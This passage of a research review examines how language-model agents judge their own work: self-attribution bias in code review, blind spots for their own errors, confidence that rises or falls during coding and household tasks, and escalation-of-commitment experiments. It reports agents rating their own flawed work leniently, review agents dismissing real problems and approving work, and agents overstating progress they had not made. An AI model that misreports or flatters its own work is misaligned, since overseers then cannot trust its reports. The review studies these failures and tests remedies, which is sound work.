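The bias can also appear when a model didn't produce the action itself, though. Researchers supplied the actions in most of the computer tests, and the models' ratings still changed. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense also found a large increase in confidence for planted answers in six open models. Off-policy tests, which use actions the model didn't produce, seem to understate the bias in code review, but they can still show it.

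A later experiment seems to conflict with the finding that telling a model who wrote a patch usually changes its rating by less than half a point out of ten. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models pick 20 story elements each from a list of 200 and then rate the selections on a seven-point scale. The elements were ready-made sentences, so a judge couldn't recognise its own writing style. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged 4.92, and those credited to another language model averaged 4.49. Whether the label was true made almost no difference.

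The two results are similar in size relative to their scales. The gap of about 0.43 points is 7% of the range on a 1-to-7 scale, and half a point is 5% of the range on a 0-to-10 scale. Labels probably have a small effect, which is easier to detect in a large experiment on a matter of taste. In the study by Khullar and colleagues, the effect of labels was much smaller than the effect of having just written the patch, so removing phrases such as "your patch" from a prompt would leave most of the bias in place.

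More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias either. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 did before it rated the security risk of code. The bias sometimes weakened when the reasoning was long, which they suggest could be because a long stretch of reasoning makes the exchange less like one in which the model has just acted. They tested only one model on one kind of task, so this is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

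### Rating, choosing and rating again

Khullar and colleagues adapted the free-choice paradigm to multiple-choice questions. Unlike in the tests described so far, the model rated several options before choosing between them. It rated every option from 0 to 10, chose one, and then rated them all again.

The effects were weaker and less consistent than for code. On ethics questions in the same-turn format, the earlier version of the study found that models rated their chosen option as less harmful than before in 70.4% of cases and more harmful in 21.9%. When the second rating came in the next turn, the figures were 48.0% and 40.8%. (The published next-turn percentages, including unchanged ratings, add up to 104, so at least one of them is wrong.) On questions of fact, models raised the rating of their chosen answer in 65.0% of same-turn cases and lowered it in 29.9%. The researchers report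 no next-turn result for factual questions.

These figures are open to Chen and Risen's objection, because an option that a model chooses is more likely to have started with a rating that was too low. Khullar and colleagues also tested filling in each of the other options as the model's answer. This control can detect a general tendency to raise the rating of whichever option is shown, but it can't remove the artefact that Chen and Risen describe, because the model's real choice is still evidence of what it preferred and the filled-in choices are not. Assigning the choice at random and comparing only assigned options would address both problems.

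The most suggestive part of this test used 1,000 invented questions with no correct option. According to the earlier version, models became highly confident after answering. Because no answer was correct, a better reading of the models' original opinion can't justify that confidence, though the artefact could still account for some of the rise.

The results for essays are even harder to interpret. The researchers ranked ten models by how their harmfulness ratings changed when an essay appeared to be their own, and labelled seven of them as harsher on themselves. But in the earlier version's count of individual ratings on ethics essays, 57.3% moved in the model's favour in the next-turn format and 14.6% moved against it. The models hadn't written the essays, so a weak effect would be consistent with the patch results, but its direction is unclear.

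### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

A more lenient rating would matter less if models still fixed their mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether they do by planting the same wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, in one of two places. It appears either in the user's message, alongside the question, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the error in the user's message but not the one in its own reply.

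The errors ranged from slips in trivial sums to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Tsui calculated what he calls the self-correction blind spot from how often a model reached the right answer in each version:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in its own turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's turn}}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%, because its recovery rate is 75% lower for its own errors. Across 14 open models that don't reason before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. The models could recognise many of these errors, since they corrected them when they appeared in the user's message.

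The two versions differ in more than whose error it is, so this may not be a strong form of self-attribution bias. In one, the model begins a new reply, and in the other it is partway through a reply that already contains an answer, at a point where most replies in its training data would end. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these differences and makes no claim about authorship.

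Other results in the same study suggest that habit explains much of the gap. Adding "Wait" after the planted error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui also found that typical training examples for non-reasoning models contain no phrases like "wait" or "hold on", whereas examples written by reasoning models contain many. Training one small model on 5,306 reasoning-model examples cut its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and a few did slightly better on errors in their own turn.

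That last result seems to conflict with the finding that more reasoning didn't help Claude Sonnet 4 rate code, but the tasks were very different. A reasoning model can redo a sum and see that the answer is wrong, whereas no calculation gives the right score for the risk of a security flaw. Reasoning may remove the bias when a model can check the answer, but not when it has to use judgement. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

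The 64.5% also overstates how often models overlook errors of their own that they could have caught. Tsui planted those errors, many of which the models would never have made. When he showed models mistakes they had made and left uncorrected, but presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have been unable to recognise the rest, whoever had made them, or may have missed them for some other reason.

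*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) repeated the comparison with agents. It presented a wrong claim first in the agent's own written thought and then, word for word, under a label marking it as coming from outside. Agents from several model families explicitly rejected the claim more often when it carried the outside label. Telling an agent to distrust itself, while leaving the claim in its thought, did not have this effect. But the agents often worked out the right answer without naming the mistake, so counting explicit corrections exaggerates the harm. The missing corrections still matter to an engineer who relies on the transcript to learn that something went wrong.

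### Reviewing in a fresh context

One remedy is to copy the work into a new conversation and ask for the review there. When Khullar and colleagues did this in their coding test, the same model's AUROC returned to 0.99. After accounting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues also found that, without labels, models showed no overall preference for their own selections. A company may therefore be able to avoid self-attribution bias without a second model, by having the same model review the work in a conversation where it doesn't appear as the model's own.

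Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 finds errors better in a fresh session than in the original one. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and scored each review with F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of real problems found. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, reliably worse than the fresh one. An earlier version of the paper reported that fresh sessions had a clear advantage over a single self-review, but Song withdrew that claim after excluding a run whose records he couldn't verify.

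Since the errors were planted, the reviewer in the original session was looking for mistakes it hadn't made. The on-policy results for code suggest that a fresh session would have a larger advantage in finding the model's own mistakes. Even the fresh reviews missed nearly three quarters of the planted errors.

A reviewer can also make code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models 116 programming problems and sent each draft to a separate reviewer, which could change the code but not run it.

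| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably but made Claude's worse, so the strength of the reviewer relative to the writer seems to matter more than whether they are the same model. The experiment did not test review in the original conversation, so it can't show how much of GPT-5.5's improvement came from the fresh context and how much from a second attempt. Self-review raised the cost per problem by 64% for GPT-5.5 and 72% for Claude, and the time taken by 76% and 58% respectively.

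Part of that extra computation is unavoidable because a fresh reviewer has to read everything again. When a follow-up question comes in the same conversation, the system can reuse computation it has already done on the earlier text, which Khullar and colleagues give as one reason developers like the format.

A fresh reviewer also lacks what the agent learned while working. If the coding agent left a table out of the migration because an engineer had told it the table was obsolete, a reviewer who sees only the script will report a missing table. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* found that review agents did much worse on code from two large industry repositories, partly because confirming bugs there took more knowledge of the project. Reviewers can be given such knowledge without the agent's conversation. The code-review tool in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*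 (2026) starts three reviewers with none of the agent's history. One works from the code alone, another can consult outside sources, and the third reads the project's written rules. But extra background doesn't always help. In Song's experiment, fresh reviewers who also saw the original request scored 23.8%, slightly below those who saw only the finished work.

A model can still be lenient when it judges work in a new conversation. Anthropic reports that its coding agents tended to praise their own mediocre work, and that giving the judging to a separate agent did not by itself remove the leniency. In early trials, the separate agent found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. An engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its verdicts were reasonable, though this was still much easier than making the original agent critical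 of its own work. The remaining leniency is general overconfidence, which affects judgments of work from any source, so rearranging the turns will not remove it.

### Beyond a single action

Khullar and colleagues describe their datasets and prompts as simple, and each patch was a single action rated straight afterwards. They did not test long agent runs or examine what happens when an agent summarises its history partway through a task, and they say it is unclear how much the bias would matter in realistic long tasks.

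An agent's bias towards its own work could be stronger or weaker in a long task than in a short one. A coding agent that has spent three hours migrating records has far more of its own work in context than a model that has written one patch, and each later step assumes the earlier ones were correct. But if a summary has replaced the agent's own turns, the work may look less like something it has just done. The summary might record only that the first script is finished. The agent could then accept the script without any bias towards its own work, because that record is all it has left to judge, though a reviewer who opens the file could still find a mistake.

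## Does confidence rise as an agent works through a task?

Confidence rises during some tasks and falls during others. Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked on software bugs, while eight newer models began simulated household tasks too optimistic and then lowered their forecasts. Neither result isolates the effect of committing to a plan, because an agent halfway through a task has also received feedback and put in effort. Few experiments vary one of these three factors while holding the others fixed.

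### What should happen to an agent's confidence

A well-calibrated agent's confidence, averaged over many tasks, should stay level as it works, because good and bad news balance out. If its first estimates are too high, the average should fall, because the agent will get more bad news than it expects.

Suppose the coding agent gives each of its migration plans an 80% chance of working, but only half of them work. It tries each plan on a copy of the data, using the trial from the earlier example, which passes 90% of the time when a plan is sound and 40% of the time when it is not. By Bayes' rule, a pass should raise the agent's confidence to 90% and a failure should lower it to 40%. About 65% of the trials will pass, so its average confidence afterwards should be

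$$0.65 \times 0.90 + 0.35 \times 0.40 = 0.725$$

If an overconfident agent's average confidence rises as it works through a task, it is making a mistake, however much feedback it has received. Commitment is one possible cause. Another is that the agent reads too much into weak results, such as a script that runs without an error message.

### Estimates during coding tasks

The closest test of an acting agent is in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025). The researchers gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 real software bugs to fix, with up to 70 tool calls for each. After every tool call, the agent estimated the chance that it would fix the bug. It made these estimates in the same conversation as the work, so its earlier choices were in its context. The researchers told it in the prompt that they were judging the accuracy of its estimates,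 not its success at fixing bugs.

All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed, even though their average confidence should have fallen. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident, and models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which may have been a sensible response to good results. But they also gained confidence, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail.

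That second rise is consistent with post-commitment confidence inflation, but the experiment can't identify its cause. Feedback, effort and commitment increased together, because each tool call returned a result, added to the work already done and built on earlier decisions. To separate them, a second copy of the model would have to read the same record, presented as someone else's work, and give its own confidence estimates.

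After submitting their fixes, the agents gave one more confidence estimate, and several Sonnet models became significantly better at telling their successes from their failures, even though they had received no test results. Growing attachment alone doesn't explain this, because the agents were most committed to their fixes at that point. Being asked about a finished fix may have led them to use evidence they had neglected while working.

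Kaddour and colleagues used separate assessors that ran on the same model as the agent that wrote the code but had done none of the work, so their estimates can't show how commitment affects an acting agent. The 100 tasks were also harder, with an average solution changing 107 lines across about four files. The table shows the average estimated chance of success at each stage.

| Model | Before the work | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | Finished patch | Actual success |
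|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The estimates fell during the work and jumped once the patch was finished. For Claude, the jump was 44 points, about twice the rise in confidence that Gemma showed when it could see its own quiz answer. No assessor had committed to anything, so commitment can't explain the jump. The assessor saw different material at each stage and was given a different prompt. Partway through, it read the agent's record so far, and the prompt told it to look for signs of confusion. At the end, it saw the patch and the changed code.

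Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but by about as much when the agent was succeeding as when it was failing. Claude's assessors lost slightly more confidence in the runs that succeeded. The drops therefore weren't a sign of good judgement, because average confidence can move towards the true success rate without the assessor getting better at telling which attempts will work.

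Estimates made before the work used less information but tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates of the finished patch. AUROC was 0.62 before the work and 0.58 after it for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. None of these differences is statistically significant, but all three are in the same direction.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the assessor from the difficulty of the task. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The first assessor estimated a 45% chance of success, noting that the agent might get the setting's exact name wrong. The assessor that saw the patch judged its logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. If seeing finished work can raise the estimate of a model that had no part in it, it probably also explains some of an acting agent's optimism at the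 end of a task.

They also checked whether assessors favoured patches from their own model, using 25 patches. GPT's average confidence was 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's, but Gemini's was 91% in GPT's patches and 72% in its own. GPT's code worked more often across the full set of tasks, so its higher rating of its own patches may have been partly deserved. Since the assessors were overconfident about both models' patches, favouritism can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

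### Asking the assessor to look for bugs

Changing the assessor's instructions reduced the overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues told the assessor to find edge cases, gaps and ways the patch could fail before estimating its chance of being correct, rather than asking whether the patch was correct. The average estimate fell from 73% to 61% for GPT, from 77% to 62% for Gemini and from 61% to 47% for Claude, but all three were still far too high.

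One patch that failed was supposed to make a library website return an extra book identifier. The ordinary assessor saw a small, sensible change and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting assessor followed the data further through the program, noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

The prompt did not always help in this way. It lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points for working patches and 12 for broken ones, making GPT more pessimistic but no better at spotting failures. Kaddour and colleagues got better-calibrated estimates by mathematically rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for working patches and 18 for broken ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. These larger gaps suggest that the bug hunt uncovered real problems, although neither is statistically significant in a sample this small.

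Instructing the reviewer to look for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. An engineer could give the coding agent the same instruction partway through its migration, but the effect is uncertain. The agent would be judging its own work, and self-attribution bias might make it dismiss the problems it found.

### When agents lower their forecasts

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did test the acting agent in its own context. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, controlled a character in a simulated home through 100 tasks, such as finding some bread, eating it and then lying down. In every round, the agent saw its earlier actions, its reasons for them and its past forecasts. In about half of the runs, the researchers interfered at least once without announcing it, for example by making the character drop an object.

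Before starting, the models expected to complete nearly everything. All eight then lowered their predictions towards the true outcome as they worked, though even their final assessments were generally too high. This counts against a simple rule that agents grow more confident once they commit to a plan, since these agents became less optimistic even after choosing their own actions, explaining them and recording their forecasts.

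Commitment may still have slowed the fall in confidence. An agent that dropped from 95% to 75% might have dropped to 60% if it had read the same history presented as another agent's work. The study didn't make this comparison, so it doesn't separate the effect of commitment from the effects of feedback or effort.

The agents also gave a probability that each forecast was exactly right, and this often changed differently from the forecast. They were more confident in their final assessments than in their first forecasts, even though the final assessments predicted less success. An engineer who asks an agent "How confident are you?" may therefore not know whether the answer refers to the chance of success or to the agent's certainty about its forecast.

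Agents kept the same forecast from one report to the next 87.5% of the time, and about nine in ten of those unchanged forecasts predicted complete success. When the forecast stayed the same, confidence in it generally rose after the agent reported progress and fell after an explicit error message. It also rose, though by less, after the agent reported progress that hadn't happened. In one run, the character dropped its bread, and the agent concluded from the empty hand that the character had eaten the bread, which was still visible on the floor.

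Such mistakes can raise confidence even when an agent hasn't committed to a plan. Late in the tasks, the agents overestimated their progress by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Similarly, the coding agent could record that it had moved every customer when its script had skipped some, and then treat that record as a reason to trust plan A.

Overconfidence also depends on the kind of feedback an agent gets. According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), web searches make agents more overconfident because a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. A code interpreter at least produces an error message when a program crashes. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found severe overconfidence in five open models that searched the web for answers to hard questions. The models' average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% by the end,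 but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

But feedback from tools can't be the whole explanation, because the Sonnet models in the study by Barkan and colleagues ran code and still grew more overconfident.

The overall average also combines two opposite trends. In runs that ended with a correct answer, final confidence was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of the run, while in the other runs it was 6 points lower. (These figures imply almost no overall change, which is hard to reconcile with a 12-point fall from the halfway mark unless confidence peaked there or the averages cover different runs.) The difference appeared in all 15 combinations of model and question set. Final confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, while no confidence measure taken halfway through exceeded 0.60.

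Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to the agents' frequent changes of direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs had at least one change, and the average was 8.5 per run. A model's confidence midway through a search often referred to an approach it was about to drop. These agents could easily drop an approach because reading a web page doesn't alter anything.

Commands in a coding task change the environment, and later steps build on the results. When Li and colleagues gave three of the models command-line tasks, the models switched approach less often, and their confidence halfway through was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78. A database migration is more like these tasks than like a web search. The comparison doesn't show whether the agents stuck with their approaches because switching took more work, because they had grown more confident, or because the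 tasks offered fewer alternatives.

Training can improve estimates made during a task. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), agents learned to match their confidence at each step to the final result, which cut their calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and actual success) from 0.42 to below 0.12 in a text-based household game. They learned to recognise from the first step which tasks they would fail. They had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task, which is what an engineer watching a single migration needs an agent to do.

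### Debates between identical models

The clearest unjustified rise in confidence comes from an experiment in which the models got no results from the outside world. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models argued assigned sides of policy questions over three rounds. Each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning after each of its speeches.

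| Opponent | After opening speech | After closing speech |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| A copy of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy, with the prompt giving the odds as 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two debaters' chances must add up to 100%, and their average bet should be 50% at every stage. This holds however good the speeches are, and even if one position is easier to defend. Yet in 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended up claiming at least a 75% chance of winning.

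Because Prasad and Nguyen assigned the sides, the rise can't come from models choosing the position they already found stronger, which is the problem Chen and Risen identified in the free-choice paradigm. The timing of the bets doesn't easily explain the rise either. Each model bet after writing its own speech but before seeing its opponent's speech from that round, which could inflate every bet. But the record became more balanced as the debate went on. A model had seen one speech of its own and none from its opponent at the first bet, and three of its own and two from its opponent by the last.

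Defending a position in public resembles commitment, but effort increased along with it, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The experiment also had no control in which a copy of the model read the same speeches without having written any. If that copy's confidence in one side rose just as much, having argued for that side would not be the cause. The models placed their first bets after giving a speech, so the study did not measure their confidence before they began to argue.

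When the prompt stated the odds, most of the rise in confidence came between the first and second bets, and the later increase of 1.3 points was not statistically significant. The starting average was exactly 50%, but models differed widely. OpenAI's o3-mini bet 50 every time after its opening speech, while Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36.

An instruction similar to the bug-finding prompt also limited the rise in confidence. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models to think about both why they would win and why their opponent could win, confidence rose by only 3.1 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. Telling a model that its opponent was highly skilled, when the opponent was really a copy of the model, reduced the rise to 6.7 points.

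The debates may exaggerate what would happen in ordinary work, because a debater's job is to make one side look strong. A coding agent needs to find out whether its plan works, and it isn't normally told to defend the plan against an opponent. The models in the debates are also old.

Longer conversations without an opponent don't produce the same rise. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, newer models answered a question and then responded to four neutral requests for more detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 3.2 points on average, mainly on open-ended questions. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.1, but neither change was statistically significant. For comparison, the models also answered the same question repeatedly in fresh conversations, which separates the effect of building on earlier answers from random variation. But the study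 used only 15 questions per model, and confidence on the factual and technical ones was already near 100%, so it could hardly rise.

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) separates the effect of new information from that of additional turns in another way. Models played guessing games in which hints arrived one at a time, and the experimenters replaced some with useless ones. On many measures of confidence, a useless hint made no significant difference, but P(True) partly followed the number of turns, and stated confidence was unstable. Still, longer conversations don't generally raise confidence, so the rise in the debates probably had more to do with arguing a side than with length.

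### Confidence at the moment of acting

A model's confidence can be badly wrong when it acts even if it hasn't risen beforehand. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested this with a chess variant in which players can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another. A player wins by capturing the enemy's royal piece. On each turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where that piece was.

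Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures on squares where it had estimated at least a 50% chance of finding the royal piece, and it found the piece once. Four other combinations of model and settings did better, from 2 out of 14 for GPT-5 mini to 4 out of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but those samples are very small.

The result is less extreme than it sounds because a correct capture ends the game, while a model can make several wrong ones in the same game. Pieces that are easy to capture are also less likely to be royal. Joshi found no method that reliably beat an even guess once the rules no longer revealed the answer. Gemini's main mistake was its confidence about something it had little means of determining. It had also been the worst-calibrated of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, so the problem may be largely specific to Gemini.

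The model gave its move and its probabilities in the same response, so the study did not measure confidence before the decision. It shows overconfidence during an action but does not separate the effect of commitment from the effects of feedback or effort.

Joshi's results also raise doubts about whether stated confidence guides actions. In turns where the model named at least two possible squares and made a capture, 74% of its captures were on squares it hadn't named. In one game, it gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20%, then captured a piece on a third for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece happened to be the royal one, so the model won despite its stated belief, and someone checking only the final result would have missed the problem.

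Barkan and colleagues found a much closer link in a separate experiment, where models decided whether to accept coding jobs that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Nearly all the decisions fitted a rule of accepting a job when the model's stated chance of success was above some threshold. The estimate and the decision concerned the same job, whereas a chess move or a single step in a migration can serve many purposes. An agent's stated confidence may therefore be a better guide to whether it will take on a job than to what it will do next once it has started.

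## Do models abandon a plan that is failing?

When a prompt states plainly that an investment has done badly, OpenAI's o4-mini usually moves most of the money elsewhere, even if it chose the investment itself. But it put most of the money into a failing division when researchers had it play an executive whose career depended on that division. In longer conversations, models often build on an early wrong answer and don't recover.

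Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. The experiments here record how models divide money or revise answers but don't measure the models' confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about confidence inflation.

### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that can't be recovered. A rational decision depends only on what each option will require and achieve from now on.

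Suppose the coding agent has spent three hours on plan A when a trial run fails. It now gives plan A a 50% chance of working and expects it to take one more hour. Plan B has an 80% chance and would take four hours. If a successful migration is worth 20 hours of work to the company, the two options are worth

$$\text{continue: } 0.5 \times 20 - 1 = 9 \qquad \text{switch: } 0.8 \times 20 - 4 = 12$$

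The agent should switch. Neither sum includes the three hours it has already spent. Past work can still matter by reducing the work that remains. If plan B would take eight hours, switching would be worth only 8, and the agent should finish plan A.

Inflated confidence can make an agent escalate its commitment to a failing plan even if it ignores sunk costs. If choosing plan A had left the agent's estimate at 70% instead of 50%, continuing would seem worth 13, and the agent would stay with the wrong plan. Someone who saw only its decision couldn't tell this mistake from a reluctance to waste three hours.

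People sometimes keep a worse option that they have worked for. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) had subjects earn a lottery by doing a task, then offered to swap it for a better one. The subjects kept the worse lottery 23% of the time. The endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it, accounted for only about a third of the effect.

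### Staw's investment experiment

In the classic experiment on escalation, from 1976, Barry Staw asked about 240 business students to play a financial executive. Some chose which of a company's two divisions would receive $10 million for research, while the others were told that a predecessor had made that choice. All the students then saw how the divisions had performed over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two divisions.

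Students gave a failing division $13.07 million on average if they had chosen it themselves, compared with $9.43 million if a predecessor had. Staw argued that people who feel responsible for a bad decision put in more money to justify it.

Chen and Risen's objection to the free-choice paradigm applies here too. Students who picked a division themselves presumably thought it was more promising, but students who inherited a predecessor's choice may not have agreed with it. Part of the $3.64 million difference may come from that earlier opinion. The students also had too little information to work out the best split, and a struggling division might be the one that most needs research.

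The finding has not held up well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers, but left out a step in which Staw's students explained their first choice. Participants gave more to whichever division had done better, and it made no significant difference who had chosen it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of attempts to repeat Staw's study, lists this failure and one mixed result. A more recent preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

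### The same experiment with a language model

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials on o4-mini. The first 2,000 closely followed Staw's design. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, given to the originally funded division.

| Who chose the division | How it performed | Staw's students | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Badly | 13.07 | 4.65 |
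| A predecessor | Badly | 9.43 | 5.18 |
| The participant | Well | 9.18 | 14.41 |
| A predecessor | Well | 8.35 | 14.19 |

The model gave a failing division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million budget when it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million when it had not, which is the reverse of Staw's result. The difference is statistically reliable but is under 3% of the budget. In 500 trials, the model never gave a failing division of its own choosing more than $8 million. Performance accounted for about 89% of the variation in the model's allocations, and whether the model had chosen the division accounted for almost none.

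This is the study's best test of commitment, because the model made a real first choice and the comparison group inherited one. The artefact that Chen and Risen described should also have made the model favour the division it had picked, so that artefact can't explain why the model gave the division less.

However, when the model had made the first choice, Barkett and colleagues also told it that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgement. This replaced a step in which Staw's students wrote their names on the case materials. The warning may have made the model follow the figures more closely, hiding a small tendency to escalate. The model may also have recognised the famous experiment and given the answer that textbooks call rational. Testing it with an unfamiliar story would help to rule this out.

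In another 2,000 trials, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had already made the first investment. In 500 of them, the vice-president proposed putting more money into a failing division, and the model never supported the proposal. The other figures are hard to interpret because the paper sometimes uses "support" to mean agreement with the vice-president and sometimes to mean support for escalation. The researchers also told the model it had played no part in the first decision, so these trials can't show how it treats its own commitments.

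### Agents that decide together

Barkett and colleagues next had two agents exchange three rounds of messages before dividing the money. Every trial involved a failing division and agents responsible for the original investment. The agents escalated in 46.2% of trials when one was a vice-president with the final say and the other was an assistant, compared with 99.2% when they were peers who decided jointly.

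These figures need checking because the paper doesn't define escalation for this experiment and some of its numbers contradict each other. It reports that the consumer division received an average of 46.2% of the money under the hierarchy and 99.2% under the peer arrangement, identical to the two escalation rates. Those averages would imply about 73% across all trials, but the paper gives 48.7%. Its discussion also groups this experiment with the earlier ones as evidence of rational decisions, which is hard to reconcile with near-universal escalation under the peer arrangement.

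Even if the rates are right, they don't measure the effect of commitment. Both pairs of agents had the same responsibility and the same bad results, and differed only in the relationship between the two agents. The peers may have escalated because each tended to agree with the other. To find out whether commitment mattered, the researchers would have needed pairs that inherited the first investment from someone else.

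The result is still a reason not to assume that a second agent will catch a failing plan. If the coding agent discusses plan A with another copy of itself, the two may reinforce each other's first opinion. A reviewer that forms its own view before reading theirs would be a better check.

### A commitment that exists only in the story

In the study's highest-stakes scenario, o4-mini played a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while its rival gained ground. The character owned stock options that depended on the division, feared losing his job, was going through a divorce and had a child's university fees to pay. In 2,000 trials, the model gave the declining division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

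The model made only one decision, after reading about someone else's twenty years of loyalty, so the result shows how it plays a character with a past commitment. It can't show what happens after the model itself commits to a plan.

The character also has reasons to favour the division that have nothing to do with sunk costs. For example, a selfish executive who was new to the company would also want to protect his stock options. The researchers also asked the model to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs, reputation and legacy, which may have suggested what kind of story they expected.

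Barkett and colleagues had no control group. They compared the allocations with an even split, which isn't necessarily right when one division is doing worse. A better comparison would keep the divorce, the fees and the stock options but say that another executive had championed the division. Separately, removing only the stock options would show how much of the allocation came from self-interest.

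The 2,000 trials also provide much less evidence than 2,000 independent decisions would, because the model often repeated the same few answers. The published percentiles show that at least a quarter of the answers were exactly 64.61% and at least another quarter were exactly 83.60%.

The experiment suggests that role descriptions matter. In the version based on Staw's design, the model gave only 23% of the money to a failing division it had picked itself. The two scenarios differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a company might be wise to avoid telling its coding agent that it designed the current database and is proud of it.

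### Who made the earlier decision?

An older test isolates the effect of telling a model that a bad decision was its own. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases in invented management scenarios. To test for escalation, they described a past decision and evidence that it had been a mistake, then asked how strongly the model intended to change it, from 0% to 100%. The prompt attributed the decision to the model in one version and to someone else in the other.

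The researchers scored each pair of answers by dividing the difference by the larger answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{a_{\text{other}} - a_{\text{own}}}{\max(a_{\text{other}},\, a_{\text{own}})}$$

Here $a$ is the intention to change the decision. A positive score means the model gave a lower $a$ for a decision credited to it than for someone else's. If it answers 80% for someone else's decision and 70% for its own, the score is 0.125. The formula can exaggerate small differences, because answers of 10% and 0% give the maximum score of 1.

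GPT-4o averaged 0.12, a slight tendency to stand by its own decisions. Malberg and colleagues ranked the 30 biases by their average across all the models, and escalation came 21st, below ten biases with averages of 0.24 or more. Another test measured whether a model dismissed more objections to a proposal after being told that it had already decided in favour, and GPT-4o scored 0.00. The models also tended to sell an investment that had lost value and keep one that had gained, the opposite of a common human mistake.

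GPT-4o had more trouble revising a first impression. In a test of conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little, the model read three points in favour of one option and a statement that this option was clearly better, then three points in favour of the other. GPT-4o scored 0.33 towards whichever option came first, even though it hadn't chosen either. Scores from different tests aren't strictly comparable, but early information seems to have influenced the model at least as much as being told that a decision was its own.

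As with the role-played executive, the models had not made the decisions themselves. But these prompts were otherwise the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of crediting the model with a decision. The small score for GPT-4o fits the small effects other researchers found when they only labelled work as a model's own. It is weak evidence about newer models, or about decisions that appear in an agent's own turns and have hours of work built on them.

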